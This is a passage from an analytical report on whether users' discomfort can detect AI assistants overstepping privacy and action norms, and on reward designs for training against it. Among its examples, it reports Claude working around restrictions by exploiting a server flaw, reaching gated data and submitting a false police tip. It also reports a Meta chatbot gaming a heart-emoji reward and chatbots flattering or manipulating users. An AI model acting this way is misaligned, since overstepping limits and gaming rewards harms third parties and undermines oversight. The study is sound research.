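Discomfort should also be compared with cheaper or more direct alternatives. The developer already knows from the log whether the assistant opened a file, used its memory or took an action, and could have a language model check the log for overreach. Or it could ask users, "Did the assistant do anything you didn't want it to do?", which is closer to what Shi and colleagues asked. If the answers reveal the same 45 overreaches with fewer false alarms, there is little reason to ask about feelings. Discomfort would have an advantage if users often sense that something is wrong before they can say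 what, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.

### Mistakes by labellers

When overreach is rare, even careful labellers' mistakes can make discomfort look like a poor detector. Suppose labellers recognise all 100 real overreaches but wrongly mark 1 percent of the 9,900 innocent interactions as broken norms. This adds 99 false cases, so nearly half of the supposed overreaches are innocent. Users reported discomfort in 60 of the real cases and, at the usual rate of 5 percent, in about five of the false ones. Measured sensitivity would be 65 out of 199, or 33 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent.

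Having two labellers helps somewhat, but cases that confuse one will often confuse the other. A better safeguard is for a small panel to review all 199 interactions marked as broken, again without seeing the user's answers. This is little work compared with labelling 10,000. The panel should also review a random sample of the interactions marked as innocent, because labellers who miss the same subtle violations as users would make sensitivity look too high.

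Finally, researchers should report sensitivity separately for each kind of overreach. The 60 percent in the example could come from users reporting 55 of 60 uninvited actions but only 5 of 40 inferences, disclosures and attempts at influence. A developer who saw only the overall figure might rely on discomfort reports to detect those last three kinds, and would miss seven out of eight cases.

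## False alarms, unnoticed violations and fading reactions

Some scholars reject creepiness altogether as a way to look for misconduct. In an interview with Daniel Solove about his book *Why Privacy Matters* (2021), the law professor Neil Richards calls it "a terrible test" for problematic uses of personal information. He thinks it flags harmless practices that people find threatening at first, such as typing a credit card number into a website. He thinks it also misses serious problems, because the worst practices are often secret and so disturb nobody, such as hidden scores that affect whether people get credit or a job. He adds that the feeling is too easy to manipulate, because technology companies and governments work hard to lower people's expectations of privacy, for example through social networks and airport security.

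Richards objects to using creepiness to decide what counts as a privacy problem. A developer can give discomfort a smaller role by treating reports of it only as an alarm and leaving the decision to labellers. The first two objections then describe false alarms and unnoticed violations, and researchers can measure how often each occurs. The third objection is more damaging because, if companies can wear down people's reactions, the error rates will change over time in the companies' favour.

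Richards would rather ask who gains power from the information. By that test, the search of the sick-leave user's mailbox would be objectionable even if the user never learned of it. But any assistant that knows its user well has some power over them, so his approach still needs norms to separate acceptable knowledge from overreach.

### Unease without a breach

People call technology creepy for many reasons unrelated to anything it has done. Ramirez Gomez et al. analysed 827 tweets, posted by 713 people between 2009 and 2020, that called a particular technology creepy and explained why. Surveillance and location tracking accounted for 251 tweets, and opaque collection or use of personal data for another 67, together 38 percent of the total. A further 241 tweets (29 percent) concerned the technology's appearance, its mere existence, general abilities such as flying or speaking, or what it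 might lead to one day.

The first group of complaints could involve broken norms, but most of the second probably could not. But the researchers did not judge whether any norm had been broken, so the tweets can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. Even the complaints about surveillance were mostly about what a technology could do. Only 69 tweets (8 percent) were about how it had actually behaved, and in 58 of those the behaviour didn't match what the person expected. An example would be a voice assistant that laughs because of a software bug.

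This is a good reason to ask users about one specific action, since overreach depends on what the assistant did. Asking them to report anything creepy would attract complaints about what an assistant is.

Novelty causes false alarms too. Ramirez Gomez et al. mention pedestrians who may find a self-driving car creepy when they notice that nobody is in the driver's seat, even though the car is only waiting for them to cross. Developers can't reliably identify such false alarms by waiting a few weeks to see which reactions pass, because well-founded objections can also fade.

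Some false alarms reflect prejudice. In *On the Nature of Creepiness* (2016), the psychologists Francis McAndrew and Sara Koehnke surveyed 1,341 people about what makes a person creepy. Respondents thought men were more likely to be creepy than women. They also associated creepiness with unusual body language and with certain hobbies and jobs, including clown and funeral director. But working as a funeral director wrongs nobody, and a person who avoids eye contact may be autistic.

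Users could react to an assistant in the same way. Some might feel uneasy when it speaks with a foreign accent, or when it refers to a male user's husband as casually as it would to a wife. A developer who treated that unease as evidence of overreach would be enforcing the users' prejudices.

To detect this, the developer can keep the conduct the same and vary only the characteristic. Suppose the assistant reads the same requested calendar entry aloud to two randomly chosen groups, using a different accent for each. If 4 percent of one group and 9 percent of the other report unease, the calendar entry can't explain the difference.

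### How much the feeling proves

McAndrew and Koehnke also offer a partial defence of false alarms. They think creepiness evolved to keep people alert while they work out whether a threat is real. Such a reaction should often occur when nothing is wrong, because needless caution usually does less harm than a missed danger.

Suppose that missing a real threat costs 50 times as much as being cautious for no reason. Caution is then worthwhile whenever the chance $p$ of a threat satisfies

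$$50p > 1-p$$

which is true for any chance above about 2 percent. Someone who became alert at that point would be wrong 98 percent of the time and still be acting sensibly.

By the same reasoning, a developer can use a signal that is usually wrong to choose which logs to read, but not to decide how the assistant should behave.

Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about how much a user's discomfort can establish. In *A Theory of Creepy* (2013), Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky argue that technology has changed faster than the norms that used to guide people, leaving them with fleeting intuitions about right and wrong. They consider these intuitions subjective and hard to generalise, and so difficult for a business to turn into policy.

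If they are right, a discomfort report is better evidence that a norm is unsettled than that the assistant broke one. Researchers could test this with the labelling sheet by checking whether reports are especially common where labellers disagree or can find no norm that applies, and less common where the assistant clearly broke an established rule. Such reports would still help a developer by showing where a panel needs to work out a norm.

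Jeremy Fischer and Rachel Fredericks (2020) make a stronger claim in *The Creeps as a Moral Emotion*. They treat the creeps as a distinct emotion, rather than a kind of fear or disgust, and as a fitting response to a person who is insensitive to basic moral considerations. An example would be a stranger who keeps standing too close and does not seem to notice the other person backing away. An assistant that works out a user's diagnosis and books a clinic, with no sign of having considered whether the user would mind, behaves rather like that stranger.

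Their theory is about people, though, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be sensitive or insensitive to anything in the relevant sense. The theory also explains when the feeling is fitting, but not how often people have it on fitting occasions. Fear is a fitting response to danger, but many people fear harmless spiders. Fischer and Fredericks therefore give developers a reason to investigate discomfort reports, but not to believe one before someone has read the log.

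### Violations that pass for help

Richards's second objection is harder to answer, because a developer cannot investigate a report that nobody made. Users do not report some violations even when they can see everything the assistant did. When Shi and colleagues showed people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies, about half of the participants overlooked flattery, and the interviews help explain why.

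Many participants saw the manipulation as ordinary good service. In one scenario, a chatbot gave a needlessly long explanation of a simple programming bug. Only 19 of the 34 participants recognised this as a way of prolonging the conversation, and some of the others took it for thoroughness. Several considered only whether the reply answered the question.

Others trusted the chatbot more than themselves. After reading a reply that flattered the user's intelligence, one participant said she would assume the AI was right to place her in the top 1 or 2 percent. She had rated her own understanding of AI at 1 out of 5. Across the group, however, these ratings were not clearly related to how much manipulation people recognised, so a developer probably could not fix this by recruiting users who know more about AI.

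These misses are systematic. A reply that resembles normal assistance causes no surprise, and one that feels kind or useful does not seem intrusive. The better an assistant disguises overreach as help, the fewer discomfort reports it will receive. (An assistant might also learn in training to conceal what would upset people.)

People sometimes become uneasy about a reply when they can compare it with another. In another scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply congratulates them, while the neutral one urges them to speak to a healthcare professional. One participant found the congratulations heart-warming at first, but after reading the neutral reply, they wondered whether stopping the medication might be a mistake and felt deceived.

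A developer could use this effect by showing a sample of users a plainer answer to their request and then asking how they feel about the original. The comparison might also make users doubt good answers, so the developer should test it on answers that labellers have cleared. It would probably help less with people who already hold a false belief, like the Claude users who gave above-average ratings to the conversations that misled them.

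Comparison doesn't help when the assistant's conduct leaves no trace in the answer, as with the secret scoring that worries Richards. Labellers then have to read a random sample of logs, including those of satisfied users. The sample has to be fairly large. If an unreported violation occurs in a share $q$ of interactions, the chance that $n$ random logs contain none is

$$(1-q)^n$$

A sample of 3,000 logs has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance of a violation that occurs once in 1,000 interactions. If labellers read 3,000 logs and find no violations, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the labellers can recognise a violation.

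### Harm to people who are not the user

Users may also notice a problem and not mind because it harms someone else. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, the chatbot summarised a paywalled article. Only 15 of the 34 participants saw a problem unaided. About half of those who recognised it, some perhaps only after the interviewer explained it, preferred that reply anyway. One conceded that the practice might be bad for the economy and society but still preferred it personally. By contrast, only one of the 31 participants who recognised the product recommendations as manipulative preferred them. The scenarios differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people object more readily when they are the target.

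The sick-leave request could easily harm someone else. Suppose the assistant finds a message in which a colleague told the user in confidence that she is pregnant. It advises the user not to name her as cover because she will soon be on leave. The user is grateful, sends the company a thumbs-up, and repeats the tip to the manager. The colleague never learns how the manager found out.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but affected other people. It identifies 118 risks and classifies the roles of the people involved. In 41 of 123 cases, the other person was communicating with the user through the assistant, for example by receiving a message it had written. In another 23 cases, the person did not use the assistant at all, such as a friend whose messages were in the user's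 mailbox or a bystander whose conversation a device had picked up. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they do not measure how common each kind of harm is.

Recipients of an assistant's messages could report discomfort if asked. A developer could label the messages as AI-written and include a link for complaints. That would not help the pregnant colleague or the bystanders, who do not know that an assistant has used their information. A developer also cannot rely on users to object on these people's behalf, since the people in Zhang and colleagues' study were much less troubled by leaks of other people's secrets.

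Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes tests with no ordinary user in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and reached data that was supposed to require an access token or a fee. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given.

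In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Claude as recalling "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

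Anthropic discovered the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent the tip. Fortune reports that the police did not know about it until then because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

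A labeller should mark the false tip as a broken norm even though the instructions allowed forms, because nobody can authorise an assistant to give the police false evidence. Discomfort could not have revealed the violation, since the people with reason to object found out only when Anthropic told them. The tip was in the log, but nobody noticed it there for ten weeks. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In this case that was partly luck, since a different spam filter might have passed the tip to a detective.

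Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An assistant for the public usually needs the internet, so its developer would have to rely more on monitoring. The developer could flag every log in which the assistant contacts someone other than the user or draws on another person's private information. Labellers could then check a sample within days.

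### How unease wears off

Richards's third objection is that people can get used to almost anything. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan develop this into a theory of how surveillance spreads. A "nick" is a use of technology that exposes people slightly more than before but carries little immediate risk, such as a doorbell camera. Each nick seems tolerable, so lawmakers ignore it, and people come to expect it. American privacy law often protects only what people reasonably expect to be private. As they expect less privacy, the law permits further nicks.

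An assistant could expand in the same way. In January it reads the user's calendar to suggest a time for a meeting. By spring it also reads the subject lines of emails, then whole emails, and by autumn it is commenting on the user's health. A simple model shows why nobody might complain. Suppose that users report discomfort only when the assistant's access exceeds what they expect by more than 1 point on some scale. Each month the company adds $s$ points of access, and the user's expectations then close a fraction $a$ of the gap. If $g_t$ is the gap in month $t$, then

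$$g_{t+1} = (1-a)\,g_t + s$$

and the gap approaches $s/a$.

If the company adds half a point a month and users close half the gap, the gap rises towards 1 but never exceeds it. After a year the assistant has gained 6 points of access without any reports. If the company had added all 6 points at once, every user would have objected. The numbers are invented, and real users probably adjust at very different speeds, but the model shows that a company could avoid discomfort reports just by expanding access slowly enough.

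The evidence that people adjust like this is indirect. Hartzog and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people came to like things more after repeated exposure, and that behaviour seemed more normal to them when it was more common. But they acknowledge open questions about whether routine surveillance makes people approve of surveillance, and how widely any such effect applies.

Public reactions to camera glasses fit the theory. Ramirez Gomez et al. contrast the fierce backlash against Google Glass in 2013 with the milder criticism of Ray-Ban's camera glasses in 2021. Familiarity may explain the difference, but the later product also looked much more like ordinary glasses. In the tweets, complaints about social media and personal devices declined over the years, while complaints about AI and personal assistants could return suddenly when the technology changed. The yearly numbers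 are small, and the researchers present them only as an illustration. If the pattern is real, people who are used to one ability of a technology can still react to a new one.

Getting used to a technology can also be reasonable. People who once feared typing their card numbers into websites mostly stopped worrying, and Richards treats this as proof that the fear was mistaken, yet he treats people getting used to social networks as proof that companies can manipulate expectations. He distinguishes the two cases by judging one practice beneficial and the other harmful, so a developer who sees reports of discomfort decline also needs to judge the practice independently.

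People can keep using something that still makes them uncomfortable. In *Still Creepy After All These Years* (2022), John Seberger and colleagues presented 751 people with scenarios about apps that invaded their privacy. Discomfort could make people less willing to use an app, but its influence also depended on factors such as how well they understood data, what they thought of apps' data practices and how ambiguous the threat was. Seberger and colleagues conclude that discomfort is becoming a normal part of using apps. Responses to scenarios are weak evidence of change over time, but the study shows why continued use is a poor sign that people are at ease.

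Chanda Phelan, Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick (2016) offer an explanation in *It's Creepy, But It Doesn't Bother Me*. They interviewed undergraduates about online data collection and noticed that a student could express both concern and a lack of concern about a practice in one sentence. They distinguish a gut feeling of concern from the concern that remains after a person weighs the risks and benefits. The considered judgement can override the gut feeling without removing it.

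This partly answers Richards, because it means people can accept a practice and still report that it makes them uneasy. It also makes such reports harder to interpret. The remaining unease is a poor reason to forbid the mailbox search if the sick-leave user has thought about the search, understands it and accepts it, but the gut feeling may be the better guide if the user merely stopped thinking about it.

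### A changed norm or a resigned user

Suppose 30 percent of users report discomfort in the month when an assistant starts drawing medical conclusions from their email, and 10 percent do so a year later. The norm may have changed, so that people now think this is acceptable, or they may have learned that their fears were mistaken. But they may also have stopped noticing, or have given up because they see no way to prevent it. Hartzog and colleagues point out that people who believe they have no meaningful choice may reasonably accept surveillance stoically, which can look like indifference.

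The uneasy users may also have left. If 200 of 1,000 users are uneasy and half of them quit, the share of users who are uneasy falls from 20 to 11 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, the developer has to keep questioning the same people over time, including those who stop using the assistant.

The developer should also separately ask users whether assistants should be allowed to do this to anyone. If the share who say no falls along with discomfort, the norm has probably changed. If discomfort falls but just as many users still say no, it is more likely that users have got used to the behavior or given up. To tell which, the developer can ask them to describe what the assistant does with their email. Users who have got used to it may have forgotten, while resigned users can usually describe it and will add that they can't do anything about it.

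A real choice provides stronger evidence than either question. The developer could ask a random group of users to choose whether the assistant may draw medical conclusions, with both options equally easy to select and the rest of the service the same either way. Resigned users should mostly refuse when they lose nothing by refusing. A switch hidden in the settings would be a much weaker test, because people who have stopped noticing the practice will not look for a way to turn it off.

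The developer can also compare newcomers with long-standing users. If newcomers are just as relaxed about a practice, the wider norm may have changed, whereas a strong reaction from them suggests that existing users have got used to it. Newcomers may also be uneasy simply because the assistant is unfamiliar, as Phinnemore and colleagues found with voice assistants, so the developer should subtract the unease that newcomers report about ordinary, requested actions.

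Even if the norm has really changed, the practice may still be unacceptable. Hartzog and colleagues warn that a law based on expectations ends up permitting "whatever people will tolerate". The same could happen to a developer's labels. If researchers repeat their vignette surveys every year, the surveyed norms may weaken at the same rate as users' discomfort. Labels and reports would then still agree, and the detector would appear to work perfectly while missing more and more overreach.

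The developer can guard against this by keeping the original survey results and requiring a reason for every later change to the labelling rules. Nissenbaum's method of evaluating new practices can supply suitable reasons. Online card payments would pass her evaluation because shoppers gain a lot and banks can reverse fraudulent charges. An assistant that diagnoses people from their email would not pass just because they had stopped complaining.

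### Checks for each error

| Error | How it shows in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or odd appearance causes unease | Reports cluster on a new feature, even where labellers found no broken norm | Compare cleared interactions with and without the feature |
| Prejudice causes unease | Reports vary with an accent, a name or a social group while the conduct stays the same | Change only that characteristic and compare the reports |
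| Overreach passes for help | Labellers find a broken norm in a visible answer that users like | Show some users a plainer answer, then ask about the original |
| The user cannot see the conduct | The log contains a violation that left no trace in the answer | Read random logs, whatever the users reported |
| Somebody else bears the harm | The user is content, but the assistant contacted an outsider or used another person's information | Review such logs promptly and give recipients a way to complain |
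| The assistant expands gradually | Each step draws few reports, although the total change is large | Describe the whole change to people who have never used the assistant |
| Users stop noticing | Reports fall among long-standing users, but newcomers still object | Compare the two groups, allowing for newcomers' general unease |
| Users give up | Reports fall, but as many people as before say the practice should not be allowed | Ask users to choose, with no penalty for refusing |
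| Uneasy users leave | The overall rate falls while individuals' answers stay the same | Follow the same people, including those who quit |
| The norm itself weakens under pressure | Reports and surveyed norms decline together | Keep the original norms and evaluate any change to them |

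## Using discomfort reports in preference learning

No developer seems to have published a system trained on discomfort reports. Some have trained models on other user reactions, such as heart emojis and complaints, and others on judgements of whether an answer leaks private information. These experiments are the closest guide to how training on discomfort reports would affect a model, but none of them involved asking users how they felt about an assistant's conduct.

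A developer could subtract discomfort from the approval score, limit how much discomfort the assistant may cause, or use the reports only to find behaviour for labellers to judge.

### Subtracting a penalty

In the simplest design, the developer trains a second reward model to predict discomfort and scores each answer as

$$\text{score} = A - \lambda D$$

Here $A$ is the predicted chance that the user approves, $D$ is the predicted chance that the user reports discomfort, and $\lambda$ sets how much approval the developer will give up to avoid discomfort.

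Suppose the sick-leave email with the uninvited clinic booking has an approval of 0.8 and a discomfort of 0.5, while a restrained email has 0.7 and 0.1. The overreaching answer wins if

$$0.8 - 0.5\lambda > 0.7 - 0.1\lambda$$

which is true whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.25. If the developer sets $\lambda$ at 0.5, the restrained email wins by 0.65 to 0.55.

This design needs no labellers, only users' answers about a random sample of interactions and the full logs of those interactions.

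Its main weakness is that an assistant can make up for any amount of discomfort by being useful enough. If the overreaching assistant also finished the user's overdue expense report and its approval rose to 0.95, it would score 0.70 and win again. The developer could raise $\lambda$, but that would also penalize innocent conduct that makes people uneasy more heavily. And no value of $\lambda$ would discourage a search that users never find out about, since its predicted discomfort is close to zero.

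### Limiting average discomfort

Choosing $\lambda$ is awkward because nobody knows how much approval a given amount of discomfort is worth. A developer may find it easier to decide how much discomfort is tolerable and look for the assistant that people approve of most within that limit:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[A] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[D] \le c$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all answers, and $c$ is the cap. With a cap of 0.2 and only the two emails to choose from, the assistant may give the overreaching one in a share $p$ of cases, provided that

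$$0.5p + 0.1(1-p) \le 0.2$$

This allows a $p$ of at most 0.25. Since the overreaching email earns more approval, training would push $p$ up to that limit, and one user in four would get a booking they hadn't asked for.

A common way to enforce such a limit is to use a penalty that adjusts itself. After each round of training, the developer measures the average discomfort $\bar{D}$ and changes the multiplier $\lambda$:

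$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta(\bar{D} - c)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ (eta) is small. The multiplier rises when discomfort is above the cap and falls when it is below, but never becomes negative, because a negative multiplier would reward discomfort.

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at zero. At first the assistant always gives the overreaching email, so discomfort averages 0.5 and the multiplier rises by 0.03 a round. After nine rounds it reaches 0.27, above the 0.25 at which the restrained email becomes the better choice. The assistant switches, discomfort drops to 0.1, and the multiplier falls by 0.01 a round. If the assistant chooses the restrained email when the two tie, it switches back three rounds later, when the multiplier is 0.24. One round of overreaching raises the multiplier to 0.27 again, and the cycle repeats. The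 assistant therefore overreaches in one round out of four, the most the cap allows. A real model would change more gradually, but the multiplier would still settle near 0.25.

The cap needs the same data as the penalty but more accurate predictions. If predictions are uniformly too low, the developer can correct a fixed penalty by raising $\lambda$, but a cap would allow more discomfort than intended. If the reward model predicted only half the true discomfort, the assistant could overreach three quarters of the time and still appear to meet the cap of 0.2, although users' real discomfort would average 0.4. The developer would have to keep checking the predictions against new reports.

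The main weakness of this design is that average discomfort can stay low despite rare, severe cases. Suppose 999 answers in 1,000 have a discomfort of 0.1, and the last is so disturbing that every user who received it would report it. The average is 0.1009, far below the cap of 0.2. The assistant could give such an answer to one user in nine before the average reached the cap. Because $D$ is only the chance of a report, a user who is horrified by a leaked diagnosis counts no more than one who is mildly uneasy about a calendar entry.

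A developer can add a second limit on the share of answers with predicted discomfort above a threshold such as 0.8, or set separate caps for health, money and messages to other people. The developer should also look at what happens to one person over many tasks. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research in which privacy violations by GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40. They reached 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because the model leaked different details each time.

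### Using reports to find cases

The penalty and the limit both train the assistant to avoid discomfort, even when its conduct was proper. In the find-then-label design, a discomfort report only sends the log to labellers. They fill in the labelling sheet without knowing whether the user reported anything, and the developer trains a reward model on their verdicts. The score becomes

$$\text{score} = A - \mu V$$

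where $V$ is the predicted chance that labellers would find a broken norm and $\mu$ (mu) is the weight on it.

The difference matters when a report is a false alarm. Suppose another user did ask for a clinic appointment, but is startled by how much the assistant knows because they forgot they had connected their mailbox. The booking again has an approval of 0.8 and a discomfort of 0.5, while an answer that only gives the clinic's phone number has 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the assistant would learn under the penalty design to give the phone number instead of making the requested booking. Labellers would see the request in the log. If $V$ is 0.05 for the requested booking and 0.02 for the phone number, and $\mu$ is 0.5, the booking scores about 0.78 and the phone number 0.69. An uninvited booking with a $V$ of 0.9 would score only 0.35.

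Labellers should also read a random sample of the unreported logs, say 1,000 of the 9,445 in the earlier example of 10,000 interactions. The 555 reported logs in that example included only 60 of the 100 overreaches, so a reward model trained on them alone would learn nothing directly from the other 40. Each sampled log should have a weight of about 9.4 in training because it represents about that many unreported logs.

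Labelling logs for overreach takes a lot of time. Two labellers who each spent ten minutes on each of 1,555 logs would need about 520 hours between them and would find about 64 overreaches, or one for roughly every eight hours of work. Only about four of the 64 would come from logs without a discomfort report, too few to teach a model much about overreach that nobody reports. The developer would have to collect more cases over many months or generate artificial ones. The labels also have to be accurate, because the assistant will learn the labellers' mistakes too.

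### Training on users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot with a design much like the penalty, except that it gives a bonus for a rare user reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from Meta AI. They preferred hearts to thumbs ratings partly because hearts had the strongest positive correlation with new users still being active in their second week. A developer who chose signals this way might reject discomfort reports, since people often keep using apps that make them uneasy.

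Users left a heart on about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. This shows that a sparse signal can be good enough to compare models, but it doesn't show that the reward model could predict which individual messages would get a heart.

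A large company could collect 100,000 discomfort reports. If users answered 5 percent of prompts and reported discomfort in 5.55 percent of their answers, as in the earlier examples, the company would need to send 36 million prompts, or one a month to three million users for a year. But nearly nine in ten of the reports would be false alarms.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and by 28 percent with the larger one. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent, respectively.

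The version with the largest weight also learned to game the reward. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model began to end conversations for no reason and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the scores, but they did not test this.

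A reward model for discomfort could learn similar spurious associations with particular words. If many reports follow messages that mention a hospital, it might penalise the word "hospital" even when the user brought it up. It might also penalise proper conduct that people dislike. The heart model scored some justified refusals too low, and filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to correct those scores.

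Users also complain in the conversation itself. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a set of about 89,000 real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 had labelled users as dissatisfied in 12 percent of them and satisfied in 5 percent. The method treats the reply that caused a complaint as the worse answer. The model in training then reads the complaint and an instruction to improve, and writes a new reply, which serves as the better answer. Training makes the new reply more likely and the old one less likely, and the updated model writes new replies for the next round.

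After two rounds of training on all the complaints, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares models' answers, rose from 37.7 to 46.6 percent. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.7 to 42.7 percent, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers.

Neither test measures overreach, and the method could miss it. If the sick-leave user asked, "Why did you book a clinic?", the original reply would be labeled worse and the new reply better, even if the new one relied on the same search of the mailbox, because nobody checks the new reply. The method would also get no training signal from users who felt uneasy but were satisfied enough not to complain.

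In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that feedback in users' replies is a noisy training signal. They labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of them, most of it negative. A language model asked to find this feedback automatically detected only 36 percent of it, and 39 percent of the turns it flagged contained none. Some of the praise was also misleading, because users gave it for harmful answers that the models should have refused to give.

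The researchers then used a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, and trained two small models to imitate the rewrites. With conversations from the WildChat collection, one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 on 80 short questions when the stronger model had read the complaint, and 6.38 when the stronger model had answered the same request from scratch. On WildBench, Vicuna scored lower when the stronger model had read the complaint (23.4) than when it had answered from scratch (28.0). Vicuna had scored 26.0 before this training.

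Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to infer unspoken wishes when it should follow clear instructions. That would work against a developer trying to prevent overreach, because an assistant that guesses at unspoken wishes is more likely to book the clinic. The DRIFT model did improve on WildBench, perhaps because its training contrasted each criticised reply with a better one. But the two studies also used different base models, so the reason is uncertain.

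### Training on norms

Other researchers have trained models on norms without using anyone's reactions. In *Context Reasoner*, for example, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve how models reason about privacy and safety rules.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to apply norms while carrying out a task. GPT-4 wrote 729 examples for them, each with a task, some information that the assistant has to share and some that it should withhold. They used 590 for training. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the reward as

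$$R = \frac{n}{N} - \frac{m}{M}$$

where the answer contains $n$ of the $N$ required items and $m$ of the $M$ restricted ones. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

Suppose the sick-leave email must include the user's name, the date and the fact that they are unwell, and should leave out the diagnosis and the clinic. An email with all three required items and the diagnosis scores $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$. One that omits the date but contains nothing restricted scores 0.67.

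This reward still allows an answer to make up for a leak with required information. *PrivAct* tries to prevent such trades. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, object that adding rewards together encourages small leaks in exchange for large gains in helpfulness. They give an answer a positive reward only if it leaks nothing. With $L$ as the share of sensitive items leaked and $H$ as helpfulness from 0 to 1, the reward in their main experiments is

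$$R = \begin{cases} -\min\left(\sqrt{L} + H^2,\ 1\right) & \text{if } L > 0 \\ b + (1-b)H^2 & \text{if } L = 0 \end{cases}$$

An email that leaks one of four sensitive items and has a helpfulness of 0.9 gets the lowest possible reward, −1. A mediocre email with a helpfulness of 0.5 and no leaks gets 0.59 if $b$ is 0.45. Helpfulness increases the penalty for a leak, so it cannot offset the leak. However, a useless email that leaks nothing still earns 0.45, which could teach a model to be evasive.

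Both groups tested their models on PrivacyLens, in which an agent writes a message after reading material that contains sensitive details. The table gives the results for Lan's method from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* and for *PrivAct* with $b$ at 0.45. Leakage is the percentage of answers that revealed something sensitive. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 3, with the *PrivAct* scores converted to that scale.

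| Method | Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 31.1 | 1.78 | 1.84 |
| Lan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 1.99 | 2.08 |
| Lan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9 | 33.9 | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Lan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 18.5 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| *PrivAct* | Mistral-7B | 20.0 | 9.4 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
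| *PrivAct* | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 6.3 | 2.13 | 2.21 |
| *PrivAct* | Qwen3-4B | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.59 | 2.58 |
| *PrivAct* | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.21 | 1.28 |

Lan's method reduced leakage by about a third in three of the four models, with little change in helpfulness. The exception, Llama, wrote few helpful answers to begin with. Lan reports that leakage among those answers fell from 38.9 to 29.4 percent. The training examples were artificial and much simpler than those in PrivacyLens, so what the models learned seems to carry over to new situations.

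*PrivAct* halved Mistral's leakage but made only a small difference to Qwen3 and the smaller Llama. With only 99 test cases, those small differences may be due to chance. The study also trained on other cases from PrivacyLens, so it is weaker evidence that the training generalizes. Its headline reduction of 12.32 percentage points is relative to a rival method, not the untrained model. The averages also understate how much leakage a frequent user would experience. When Mistral answered every case ten times, it leaked at least once in 41.4 percent of cases after training, down from 57.6 percent before.

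The absolute leak rates are not comparable between the two studies, because the studies used different models as judges and in *PrivAct* three copies of the model drafted, criticised and revised each answer. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 18.2 percent of cases in one study and 9.7 percent in the other.

The norms in this training came from GPT-4 in one study and from PrivacyLens's lists of sensitive items in the other. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the find-then-label design because people judged the answers, although language models found the cases. Three models wrote scenarios and answers, and the researchers kept pairs where all three agreed that at least one answer leaked something sensitive. Then 599 people judged a total of 1,350 pairs. They marked whether each answer leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, chose the better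 answer and explained why. Annotators who judged the same answer agreed about leaks 78 percent of the time.

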